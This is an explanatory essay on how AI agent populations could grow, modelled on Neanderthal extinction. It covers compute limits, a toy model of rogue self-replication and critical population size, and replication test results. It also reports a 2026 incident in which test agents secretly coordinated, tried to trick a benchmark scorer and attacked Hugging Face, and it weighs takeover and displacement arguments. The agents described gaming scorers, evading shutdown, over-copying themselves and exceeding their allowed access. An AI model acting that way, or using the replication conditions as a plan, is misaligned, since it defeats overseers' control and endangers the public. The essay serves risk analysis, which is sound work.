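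A contract can shift a large AI population from one model to another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. At 0.8 to 4 H100-equivalents per agent, Colossus 1 can run roughly 75,000 to 375,000 frontier agents. That many agents could switch from xAI's models to Anthropic's without any change in the total amount of hardware. In a demographic model this would look like an extremely fast replacement, although it resulted from a business decision rather than competition between the models.

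The number of instances depends on customers' demand and on how owners divide their chips between AI agents and other uses. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Google's own models. Third-party estimates suggest that Meta used around half of its compute to recommend posts and advertisements in mid-2025. Epoch AI thinks this share has probably fallen since, because Meta has prioritized frontier AI.

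Governments can limit the supply of chips, power and land, but not perfectly. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total compute. Export controls may still have slowed the growth of AI populations there.

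Each company can choose to run fewer instances, but this limits overall growth less than it may appear to, because if customers then go to a competitor, the competitor has a reason to run more. Karnofsky expected people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous, because it is profitable. The recent growth in investment fits that expectation. The AI population could therefore triple every year without any system copying itself. That growth would result from human choices, which companies, their customers and governments could in principle change.

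Restricting the number of AI instances but not the hardware creates a different risk. If people allowed human-level AI to run on only a small fraction of the world's chips, the AI population would be far below the carrying capacity, and anyone who gained access to the remaining chips could restart the first phase of growth and fill them within days. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Limiting chips and power doesn't leave this spare capacity, because it lowers the carrying capacity itself.

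## Whether AI agents could multiply outside their developers' control

An AI agent that escaped its developer's control would no longer have a company to pay for its hardware. It would have to find compute for itself and keep using it while the owners tried to shut it down. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has treated this as a separate threat since 2024 and calls it "rogue replication".

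AI agents outside their developers' control would multiply only if they added members faster than they lost them. They might do so using stolen compute. Criminals already mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission, and Crawley and Tanaka warn that AI agents could take compute in a similar way.

### Agents that work alone

In the simpler of Crawley and Tanaka's two models, every agent tries to add others by itself. The model uses five quantities:

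- N is the number of active units, the running systems that can help add others.
- τ (tau) is the average time that one attempt to add units takes.
- q is the probability that a single unit's attempt succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of units that a successful attempt adds.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of existing units that the population loses during a period of length τ.

In each period, N units add κqN new ones on average and lose μN, so the population changes at this rate:

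τ × dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Dividing by N and τ gives a growth rate of (κq − μ) ÷ τ. It is positive only if q is greater than μ ÷ κ.

The system in the earlier example needs about 15 days to set up a second one on a rented server. If providers shut down 2% of such systems every day, the population loses 26% over those 15 days. If each success adds one system, more than 26% of attempts must succeed for the population to grow. With a success rate of 50%, it grows by 1.6% per day and doubles in about 43 days. With a success rate of 20%, it shrinks by 0.4% per day. If providers shut down 5% a day instead, the required success rate rises to 54%, so even a population with a 50% success rate shrinks.

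Copying the weights faster would make almost no difference, because that step takes so little of the 15 days. Shortening the whole attempt would help much more. If an attempt took three days, the population would lose only 6% of its members in that time, so a success rate just above 6% would be enough for growth.

This model has no critical population size, because doubling the number of units doubles both the additions and the losses. A small starting population could still die out by chance, as in Haldane's calculation, but on average 1,000 independent agents grow or shrink at the same rate as ten.

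### How cooperation creates a critical size

In the second model, all N units work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ units for every existing member, so the equation becomes:

τ × dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ ÷ κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call the critical success probability, p_crit. If larger groups succeed more often, a small population can shrink even though a larger population of the same agents would grow. This is a strong Allee effect. Allee effects also threatened small Neanderthal populations in Vaesen and colleagues' simulations.

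To work out how success rises with numbers, the model treats an attempt as a search through branching options. Each further level of the search multiplies the work by a fixed factor and solves a fixed share of the cases that have failed so far. If N units also do N times as much useful work as one, the probability of failure falls as a power of the population size:

1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N ÷ N_ref)^(−β)

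Here N_ref is the size of a population that someone has tested, and p_ref is its success rate. The exponent β (beta) is the collaboration gain, which measures how quickly failures become rarer as the population grows. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) ÷ (1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that their joint attempts succeed 10% of the time. The population needs a 20% success rate to grow, so the failure rate must fall from 90% to 80%. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the population reduces the failure rate by only 2.4% of its current value. The success rate is about 12% with 32 agents, 18% with 256, and just over 20% with 512. The threshold is 16 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

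Growth just above the threshold would be slow. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, which gives the required 20%. According to the equation, a population of 512 would take about 74 attempts to double and then only about 85 more to reach a million. The first doubling would take three years if each attempt took 15 days, or nine days if each took three hours.

Speed therefore matters a great deal above the critical size, but it can't stop a smaller population from shrinking. In Flores's model, even a small group of modern humans grows relative to the Neanderthals, but the sixteen agents in the example decline however quickly they copy themselves. If they made attempts ten times as often and lost the same fraction of their members per attempt, they would die out ten times as fast.

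The threshold is also more worrying for AI agents than for people because a developer can start thousands of agents at once, while a small human group can reach a critical size only by growing or receiving migrants. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but that its published results on security tasks cover groups of no more than 16 agents. They propose that developers increase the number of agents in stages, measure how the success rate changes at each stage, and repeat the tests for every new generation of models.

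### How sensitive the threshold is

The figure of 463 depends heavily on the collaboration gain, because the formula uses 1/β as an exponent. The table varies β and keeps the other values from the example.

| Collaboration gain (β) | Fall in the failure rate per doubling | Critical population size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.7% | about 2.1 million |
| 0.025 | 1.7% | about 1,780 |
| 0.035 | 2.4% | about 463 |
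| 0.044 | 3.0% | about 233 |
| 0.069 | 4.7% | about 88 |

Values of β from 0.025 to 0.069 are realistic for one kind of task, software security. Crawley and Tanaka estimated them from OpenAI's benchmark results for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, with groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. The estimates varied only with how much reasoning the agents were set to do, yet the difference between the lowest and highest changes the critical size about 20-fold. On a test of difficult web searches, the estimates were between 0.113 and 0.328, which would put the critical size below 50 agents.

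Neither benchmark tests whether agents can add members to their population, and each estimate of β rests on only three group sizes. Many other curves would fit three points equally well and give very different results for 500 agents. Crawley and Tanaka therefore use the estimates only to check that the results don't contradict their model.

The loss rate also has a strong effect. If defenders increased losses by a quarter, the required success rate would rise from 20% to 25% and the critical size from 463 to about 2,930. If the agents were better, so that 16 of them succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size would fall to about 244.

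The threshold for growth also depends on how well the agents work together. If they often duplicate one another's work, so that 100 times as many agents do only about 28 times as much, the threshold rises to 1,714 agents. If a shared communication channel limits their useful work, the threshold may be about 550, or no population may be large enough to grow. In a version where crowding eventually makes the group less effective, the population grows only between 761 and 2,610 agents, so it would stop at the upper limit instead of taking over ever more machines.

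### What the equations leave out

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and say that it does not establish whether present agent populations are near a threshold. It assumes that compute never runs short and that each success makes room for more units in proportion to the population's size. Unlimited growth depends on the second assumption. If a success instead made room for 100 units however many agents took part, and the population lost 20% of its members per attempt, it could never grow beyond 500, because at that size it would lose 100 units per attempt, as many as it could add.

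The loss rate is also constant in the model. In practice, a larger population uses more electricity and network traffic and is probably easier to notice, so its loss rate could rise as it grows. Many agents can also be lost at once. If a provider closed an account running a quarter of a population of 600, the population would fall to 450, just below the threshold in the example, and the remaining agents would tend to die out.

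The equations also describe an average, which can differ greatly from what usually happens. With a κ of 1 and a μ of 0.2, a population grows by 80% after a successful attempt and shrinks by 20% after a failed one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the average size across many such populations stays level, but only because a few lucky ones grow enormously. A population of 463 agents that makes ten attempts and succeeds in two, the expected number, shrinks to about 252.

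With these values, a typical population would grow only if the success rate exceeded about 27.5%, which takes about 7,800 agents. If the gains and losses per attempt were a tenth as large, about 620 agents would be enough. So the published threshold of 463 is better read as the size at which growth becomes possible on average than the size at which it becomes likely.

### What replication tests have found

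Tests of real models give some idea of how often attempts might succeed, but they measure only parts of the process or make it easier than it would be outside a laboratory. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published RepliBench, which tests whether models can obtain resources, get hold of a model's weights, start the model on other hardware, and keep it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models tested struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

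The tests took place in a sealed environment, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. UK AISI regards failure on individual tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate, but it doesn't regard success on all of them as proof that it can. For example, if replication required five independent steps and a model succeeded at each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five in only about 8% of attempts.

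Models' success rate on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. UK AISI adds that these abilities are improving only in controlled, simplified environments, so the 60% can't simply replace q in the growth equation. It also found no evidence at that point that models were trying to replicate without being prompted.

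Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested how readily 21 models copy themselves once they have access to the necessary hardware. They gave the models jobs that might call for more running copies, such as keeping an online service fast as demand rose, but did not tell them to replicate. More than half of the models tended to make more copies than the job required.

A model's success at copying itself did not predict whether it made too many copies. In the load-balancing test, Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials, but only Qwen made too many copies, and it did so in every trial. When Zhang and colleagues told models not to use the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating and o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90% to 20%, but a version of Qwen3-32b still replicated in 90% of trials. The models already had access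 to the hardware, so these results are about their tendency to copy themselves, not their ability to acquire compute.

In a later test that included losses, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, asked models to keep a service available while an automatic process repeatedly shut down running copies. Of 21 model configurations, 18 started at least one new copy in some of their trials, but 14 never created a separate copy beyond the reach of the shutdowns. The most successful configuration created one in 70% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most copies, 90, but created a lasting one in only 20% of trials. Making many copies helped it little because most of them were where the process kept shutting them down.

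*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into deliberately weak machines and set up working copies there. Success rates ranged from 0% to 81%, depending on the model.

These tests probably make replication look easier than it would be against alert defenders, because their conditions were artificial. But most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones are more capable. The critical size depends on the success rate of hundreds of agents working together, which none of the tests measured.

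### Recruitment in the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed that large numbers of agents can join a shared effort without their developer's permission. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

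One agent started an unauthorised message board on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had received impossible tasks.

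Membership grew from one to 50 in a few hours, doubling in about an hour or less. But this rate describes how quickly news of the board spread among agents that were already running. Many of the later members came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Activity dropped after many runs, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, ended around the start of 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended at the same time.

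Recruitment of this kind is not sustained reproduction, because OpenAI had started every recruit and was paying to run it. Recruitment could continue only until the supply of such agents ran out. To sustain growth, the agents would have had to keep replacing their losses after OpenAI stopped launching new batches. The sudden end of so many runs also shows that a constant loss rate can describe real agents poorly.

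The incident offers some support for the idea that cooperation increases success. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that similar agents would probably not have reached alone, partly because some members risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. But the agents found no general way to trick the scorer during the week METR studied, and they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. METR couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

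One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. That is reasonable as a warning about agents acting together, but the incident is much weaker evidence that they could maintain a population. By 1 September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents wouldn't swarm and escape their testing environments. To multiply independently, an agent must leave its test environment and then keep access to compute for long enough to create another agent.

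### Growth inside a developer's own systems

Agents may not have to leave the developer to multiply outside its control. A "rogue deployment" is a group of agents running inside an AI company without its authorisation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses METR's research, one possible motive comes from training. Developers reward models for convincing them that a problem is solved, and models given very hard problems often cheat. An agent could therefore seek more compute to finish its assigned task, even if it had no separate aim of spreading.

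Unauthorised agents inside a data centre might find the weights, idle chips and working tools in one place. Their generation time could then be closer to the 17 minutes in the earlier example than to the 15 days an agent needs to save for a rented server. Their loss rate would depend largely on how quickly the developer detects and removes them. Crawley and Tanaka list the loss rate among the quantities researchers need to measure.

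The agents in the July incident used their main message board for about five days within the period METR studied. Five days is a third of a generation for the agent that has to rent a server, but more than 400 generations for one that can use idle chips. Removing unauthorised agents after five days could therefore prevent any growth in the first case but be far too late in the second.

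## Whether humans and AI systems compete for the same resources, and how fast humans could decline

In the hominin models where a small edge leads to extinction, Neanderthals and modern humans live on the same limited food and territory. AI systems don't eat, so their number could grow a thousandfold without reducing anyone's food supply. Whether that growth would reduce the human population depends on which scarce resources both humans and AI systems need and how much of them the AI systems use.

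### The evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans shared a niche

Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, treated archaeological sites like animal sightings. They selected sites with reliable radiocarbon dates and sorted them into three climate phases between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. They took the temperature and rainfall for each phase from a climate model, then used a computer program to work out the conditions in which each population's sites tended to occur.

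In the two earlier phases, Neanderthals and modern humans lived in broadly overlapping climates. At the start, Neanderthals lived where the average yearly temperature was between −1 and 12 °C. Modern humans had a slightly narrower temperature range and almost the same limit on rainfall. In the last phase, when Europe was milder, modern humans spread across most of central and southern Europe, while the Neanderthals' range shrank to Mediterranean regions.

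Banks and colleagues tested whether climate explained that retreat by mapping where the conditions Neanderthals had lived in during the preceding cold phase existed after the warming. They found far more suitable territory than the Neanderthals occupied, so they attribute the retreat to competition with modern humans.

However, the map was a poor guide to where Neanderthals lived. Its strictest version covered 46% of the study area and included three of the five Neanderthal sites from the mild phase. A random map of that size would include at least three about 43% of the time. According to the paper's text, the Neanderthal maps beat chance at the 5% level, but its table gives probabilities of 6% to 14% for this map, and those leave out random maps that do equally well.

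Another problem is that the Neanderthals may have disappeared before the retreat that Banks and colleagues set out to explain. The mild phase began 38,600 years ago, but Roberts and Bricher cite research that found no reliably dated Neanderthal site in Europe younger than 39,000 years. They also describe a 2013 review of late Neanderthal dates from 11 Iberian sites. It rejected the dates from nine sites and found the other two to be more than 10,000 years older than earlier estimates.

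Two populations can live in the same climate and eat different animals, so even a clear overlap in climate would not prove that Neanderthals and modern humans depended on the same limiting resource. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* notes that competing species can coexist if food supply and niche differences allow it. In their habitat study, Degioanni and colleagues say that nobody has substantiated direct confrontations between the two populations, but that the mere presence of modern humans may have kept Neanderthals out of the best territory. A shared niche is therefore plausible but not established.

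### When competitors can coexist

Ecologists often model two competitors with the Lotka–Volterra equations. For a valley with E people in the eastern group and W in the western group, the equations are:

dE/dt = r₁E × (1 − (E + cW) ÷ K₁)

dW/dt = r₂W × (1 − (W + bE) ÷ K₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the groups' growth rates when food is plentiful, and K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities if each lived alone. The coefficient c is how much of the east's limiting resource one western person uses, relative to one eastern person. The coefficient b is the equivalent for an eastern person's use of the west's limiting resource.

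A group is safe if it can grow from small numbers while the other group is at full strength. The west can do this if bK₁ is less than K₂, and the east can do it if cK₂ is less than K₁. If both conditions hold, the groups coexist. If only one holds, the group that meets it excludes the other. If neither holds, the winner depends on the starting numbers.

Suppose the valley could support 3,000 easterners or 2,900 westerners, and everyone eats the same food, so b and c are both 1. Once 3,000 easterners fill the valley, the population is 100 above the level at which the western group stops growing, so that group shrinks until no westerners are left.

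If the western group instead lives largely on fish, and each person uses only half as much of the other group's food as a member of that group does, b and c are both 0.5. The populations then settle at about 2,070 easterners and 1,870 westerners. The valley supports more people in total because they now use the fish as well.

The conditions for exclusion and coexistence don't depend on the growth rates r₁ and r₂. If the eastern group multiplied a thousand times as fast, the final numbers in both examples would be the same. With equal carrying capacities and identical diets, fast growth would not exclude either group, because both stop growing when the valley is full and, apart from drift, keep the shares they have by then.

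Hardin's faster depositor wins because he still earns more interest when the bank is full. Similarly, modern humans in Flores's model still die less often when food is short. Fast copying gives an AI population an advantage while there is room to grow. To exclude people, it would also have to maintain its numbers when a shared resource is so scarce that human births no longer replace deaths.

### What people and AI systems each need

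People and AI systems could compete for electricity, land, water and paid work. Their other needs differ, since AI systems don't use food and people can live without the chips that AI systems need to run.

| Resource | Effect of a shortage on people | Effect of a shortage on AI systems | Competition at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Fewer births and more deaths | None directly | None directly |
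| Chips | Little effect on survival | Fewer instances | Slight |
| Electricity | Higher bills, then failing pumps and refrigeration | Fewer instances | AI hardware needs about 0.6% of world supply |
| Land | Less food | Fewer sites for data centres and power plants | Very small worldwide |
| Water | Less to drink and to irrigate crops | Costlier cooling | Mainly local |
| Paid work | Less money for food and housing | Less revenue to pay for hardware | Limited to tasks AI can do |

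The electricity figure comes from comparing the 22 gigawatts that would power all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 with world generation of about 3,500 gigawatts. Data centres use more than this in total because they also run ordinary servers. They use a much larger share of the electricity in places with many data centres, where households may face higher bills long before the world runs short of power.

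AI systems would compete with humans for land mainly because they need electricity. Suppose all AI hardware ran on solar farms that produce an average of 10 watts per square metre. One H100-equivalent uses 1.1 kilowatts, so it would need 110 square metres. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of cropland and pasture, or 6,000 square metres per person. About 55 H100-equivalents would take up as much land as one person's share, which makes the competition coefficient about 0.02.

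At that rate, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 2,200 square kilometres of solar farms, equal to less than 0.005% of the world's farmland. But the earlier example of yearly tripling ended with 860 billion instances. If each used one H100-equivalent, their solar farms would cover about 95 million square kilometres, twice the area of the world's farmland. An AI population of that size could cause hunger by taking farmland. Better chips, nuclear power or solar farms in deserts would postpone the conflict over land, perhaps indefinitely.

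Water can become scarce sooner in some places, because a data centre may draw on the same river or aquifer as nearby farms. Operators can use less water by recirculating it or cooling with air, though these methods may need more electricity.

Food doesn't currently limit human numbers in the way the Lotka–Volterra equations assume. In most rich countries, women have fewer than two children on average even though food is plentiful. AI systems could use a large share of the world's electricity without affecting how many children people have, and human numbers could fall in the same period for unrelated reasons. To calculate how fast competition could reduce the human population, we have to assume a much tighter link between a shared resource and births than exists today.

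### The limit on human decline

Suppose humans and AI systems do depend on one resource, and that births become rarer as it runs short. Let H be the number of people, F their yearly birth rate and β their yearly death rate. Let A be the number of active units and μ their yearly loss rate. The AI population adds members a times as fast, relative to its size, as humans have children. The two populations change at these rates:

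dH/dt = H(F − β)

dA/dt = A(aF − μ)

As the AI population grows, it uses up the resource and F falls. AI growth stops when additions equal losses, or aF = μ. At that point F = μ ÷ a, so the human population declines at this rate:

human decline = β − μ ÷ a

If μ ÷ a is greater than β, the result is negative. Humans can then survive a level of scarcity that the AI systems can't, and the AI population disappears. Flores's model is the special case where a is 1 and μ is sβ, which gives the edge of β(1 − s).

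Because μ ÷ a can't be less than zero, human numbers can't fall faster than β. If everyone has the same yearly risk of dying and life expectancy is 73 years, roughly the current world average, β is 1 ÷ 73, or 1.37% a year. The table shows how the decline depends on the AI population's losses and its speed.

| AI loss rate | AI additions relative to human births (a) | Human births per year once AI growth stops | Change in human numbers | Time for human numbers to halve |
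|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per day | 500 times | 1.46% | None; the AI population shrinks instead | Never |
| 2% per day | 1,000 times | 0.73% | −0.64% per year | 108 years |
| 50% per year | 100 times | 0.50% | −0.87% per year | 80 years |
| 50% per year | 1,000 times | 0.05% | −1.32% per year | 53 years |
| Any | Unlimited | 0 | −1.37% per year | 51 years |

Beyond a certain point, faster AI copying makes almost no difference to how fast humans decline. If each AI unit added another every three hours, a would be about 170,000, given the current human birth rate of about 1.7% per year. If the AI population also lost 2% of its units per day, human numbers would halve in a little under 51 years. If each unit instead added another every three minutes, they would halve only about two months sooner.

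The human share of the combined population can fall far faster than the number of humans. Replacement took 58 days in the example with three-hour generations. If no children were born in that time, a population of 8 billion people would fall by about 17 million, or 0.2%, from deaths that would have happened anyway.

If births stopped, everyone alive today would be dead after roughly a century, since very few people live past 110. A constant death rate of 1.37% a year would instead have the last of 8 billion people dying after more than 1,600 years, because it ignores how the risk of dying rises with age. This assumption affects the halving time much less. The population would halve in 51 years at the constant rate, or in 36.5 years if everyone died at exactly 73 and there were equal numbers of people at every age. The real figure is probably between the two, because the world's population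 is fairly young.

This limit hardly mattered for the Neanderthals. With an average lifetime of 35 years, they could have declined by up to 2.9% a year through a lack of births, but an edge of 0.1% or 0.2% was enough to end them over thousands of years. An AI population, however, can grow so fast that the length of a human life determines how long the human decline takes.

The limit holds only if scarcity reduces births and leaves the death rate unchanged. A real famine also kills people, as do war, untreated disease and the loss of heating in winter. For the human population to fall by 99% within ten years, the death rate would have to be about 34 times as high as it is now, even with no births. A model of small demographic edges can't estimate the probability of deprivation or violence on that scale.

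Rapid AI growth could still make such a catastrophe more likely by leaving people less time to respond. If a population takes 50 years to fill its niche, governments can observe its effects and change their policies, but if it takes 58 days, they may have to rely on the laws and food reserves they already have.

### How people could lose their income

Economists have a version of competitive exclusion based on the work of Thomas Malthus. A population grows until its living standard falls to the level at which each generation just replaces itself. *A Malthusian Model of Hybridization in Human Evolution* (Chu, 2025) applies this idea to Neanderthals and modern humans. Adults in the model hunt and gather on equal shares of a fixed territory and use part of their food to raise children. Each group has a "Malthusian potential", which rises with its hunting skill, working hours and desire for children,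 and falls with the amount of food needed to raise each child.

Leaving interbreeding aside, the total population grows until the group with the higher potential has one child per adult. If its potential is 2% higher than the other group's, the other group has 0.98 children per adult and shrinks by 2% per generation. As the losing group shrinks, it occupies less land. The survivors are better hunters but no better fed, because the extra food supports more people.

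An AI population with an enormous potential would push the other group's births towards zero. But scarcity in Chu's model never kills adults, so the losing group would still last one more generation. This is the same limit in another form, and it has the same weakness.

The economist Robin Hanson has applied Malthusian reasoning to minds that their owners can copy, most fully in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, about computer emulations of human brains. If operators can add workers cheaply and quickly, wages fall towards the cost of running another copy. Suppose a server that rents for $20 an hour does the work of ten accountants. Operators profit from adding servers as long as an hour of accounting sells for more than $2, so competition pushes the price towards $2, which is too little for an accountant who needs $5 an hour for food and rent.

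If chips are scarce, operators bid up the rent on servers, so the price of accounting stops falling sooner. The argument applies only to work that AI systems can do. Accountants might move into jobs that still need a person, but if many moved at once, pay in those jobs would fall too.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how this could lead to deaths. In its scenario, more capable AI comes into wide use and pushes people out of economically valuable work, leaving them unable to afford what they need to survive. This could happen without anyone intending it or any single AI system causing it. People without jobs may still be able to live on savings or on support from relatives or the public, so the paper's proposed remedies include making sure that people's social and economic needs are met.

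In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern from jobs to the institutions that could help. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems supply these instead, people may gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or hostile AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe. Any fall in human numbers would then follow the loss of control, and its speed would depend on what those institutions did.

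*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique that examines this scenario and another by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, says that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their power. The assumption is questionable because AI companies currently depend on customers. If millions of people lost their wages, they would buy less, and companies that sell to them would have less money to spend on AI. That might slow the process or give voters time to react. This effect would offer less protection if AI companies came to earn most of their money from other automated businesses.

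### Ownership, trade and redistribution

In the Malthusian model, land passes to whichever group is more numerous. In an economy with property rights, people keep their land even when outnumbered, and its value may rise if AI operators want it for power plants. Hanson expected people to live largely on investments once their wages were no longer competitive. This would work well for people with assets, but many people own little besides their ability to work. Five companies hold most of the world's AI compute.

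Redistribution could cover the rest. If food, housing and basic care cost $3,000 per person per year, providing them for 8 billion people would cost $24 trillion, a little over a fifth of current world output. If AI made the economy ten times as large and prices stayed the same, the cost would be about 2% of output. But demand from AI operators could raise the price of land and energy. Governments would also have to be willing and able to collect the tax, and the argument about gradual disempowerment is a reason to doubt that they would be.

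Another reply relies on trade. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, expects AI systems whose goals differ from ours to seek legal rights and then sell their labour for property (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Effective Altruism Forum). He thinks the overall effect on humans may well be positive, because specialisation makes both sides more productive.

The principle behind this is comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or grow ten baskets of vegetables in a day, while a person can write one report or grow one basket. In the time it takes to grow a basket, the AI system could write ten reports and the person only one. If the person grows vegetables and trades a basket to the AI system for five reports, both sides gain, even though the AI system is better at both tasks.

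Comparative advantage guarantees that voluntary trade beats no trade, but it doesn't guarantee a living. If a person rents a vegetable plot and a solar company offers the landlord more for it, the renter has nothing left to sell, whereas someone who owned the plot would benefit from the offer. Trade protects people to the extent that they still own something others want, or can do work worth more than the food and space they need.

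A 2005 model by Horan and colleagues supports the trade argument less than it first appears to. As Chu describes it, the biologically less efficient of two human species dies out unless trade makes up for its disadvantage. But Roberts and Bricher describe the relevant advantage as division of labour within the modern human population. If so, trade in the model helped modern humans compete with Neanderthals and did not help the Neanderthals.

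### Whether the costs of conflict protect the weaker side

A July 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum directly addressed the Neanderthal comparison. It began under the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith 2024), which sets out what would make it rational for an AI system to try to take over the world. Carlsmith argues that if takeover isn't easy, an AI system has to weigh the chance and consequences of failure against the best it could do peacefully.

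Barnett replied that an AI system will usually do better by earning money and buying what it wants than by going to war. War is expensive and can fail, and it gives everyone whose goals it threatens, including other AI systems, a reason to resist. He also doubts that AI systems would unite against humans, and thinks future wars are more likely to have both people and AI systems on each side.

Erich Grunewald answered that all of this was also true of modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence was costly and risky for modern humans, trade might have avoided those risks, and no single leader controlled everyone. The Neanderthals died out anyway, and he thought modern humans were largely responsible. He also saw a parallel in that AI systems might compete with people for land and energy, and their population might be larger and grow faster. He called the analogy imperfect and only one reason among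 several for concern.

Barnett accepted that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. But he rejected the broader claim that a more intelligent population will, by default, develop goals that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share values. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was weak.

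Grunewald is right that the prospect of losses from fighting didn't save the Neanderthals, but this may be because violence had little to do with their extinction. Flores's model includes no attacks, and Vaesen and colleagues argue that Neanderthals could have died out through small numbers alone. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a stronger population will choose war when it expects serious losses. It does show a gap in Barnett's argument, since a population can lose its livelihood through competition that neither side would call a conflict.

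Ice Age Europe also lacked the lawful alternatives in Barnett's argument. As far as anyone knows, Neanderthals and modern humans had no common courts or property titles, and a group that lost its hunting grounds couldn't demand compensation. People today have these institutions, so the Neanderthal outcome is weaker evidence about a society in which AI systems obey property law, though it becomes more relevant if those laws stop protecting people.

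In *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) had already imagined such a society. Scientists bring back Neanderthals, engineer them to be smarter and stronger than us, and integrate them into our society. Eventually they are numerous enough to defeat all other humans if they join forces. Barnett would still doubt that they would wipe us out in the near to medium term, because they probably wouldn't want to, even if their values were quite different from ours. He thinks anyone who predicts our extinction, whether by these Neanderthals or by AI, should explain specifically how it would happen.

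The thought experiment about reviving Neanderthals assumes much of its conclusion. The Neanderthals grow up among us, under our laws, and presumably form friendships and families with us. They reproduce at a human pace, which would leave us decades to expand farming and settle disputes. If their numbers doubled every month, we could face hunger even if none of them wished us harm. AI systems would not eat our food, but they could cause a similar shortage if they outbid people for land and energy.

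Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the comment Barnett was answering was about a takeover, not extinction. He considers extinction unlikely even if AI systems take over, and in the same discussion he put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 25%. He also thinks a trillionth of future resources would easily be enough to let everyone live as long as they want. If he is right, keeping people alive would take very little, but they would depend on someone else's willingness to provide it.

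Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the 2024 discussion, described how a peaceful takeover could still end badly. AI systems might gain control lawfully and then decide that people use too many physical resources. They could change the law to reduce people's rights, then cull the population and leave a small remnant in "something resembling a nature reserve". Barnett said he basically agreed that people should try to shape the outcome. In this scenario, property law would not protect people, and the population could fall faster than it would through natural deaths.

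## Whether greater numbers can make up for lesser ability

In a Cold Takes post, Karnofsky describes a more direct danger than losing land or wages. He argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Other writers had mostly attributed that power to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but Karnofsky argues that large numbers could take the place of superior ability.

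### The premises of Karnofsky's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do any intellectual work that a skilled person can do from a computer.
2. Their population is comparable to humanity's, or soon will be.
3. They coordinate with one another against people.
4. They can secure hardware that people are unable to shut down.

If all four hold, Karnofsky expects the AI systems to earn money, recruit people, develop weapons and eventually control more resources than human civilisation. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack us using only the internet.

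The several hundred million copies in his estimate would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. If there were 300 million copies, people would still outnumber them about 27 to one. The copies would approach the human population in number only if they earned enough to rent or buy much more hardware.

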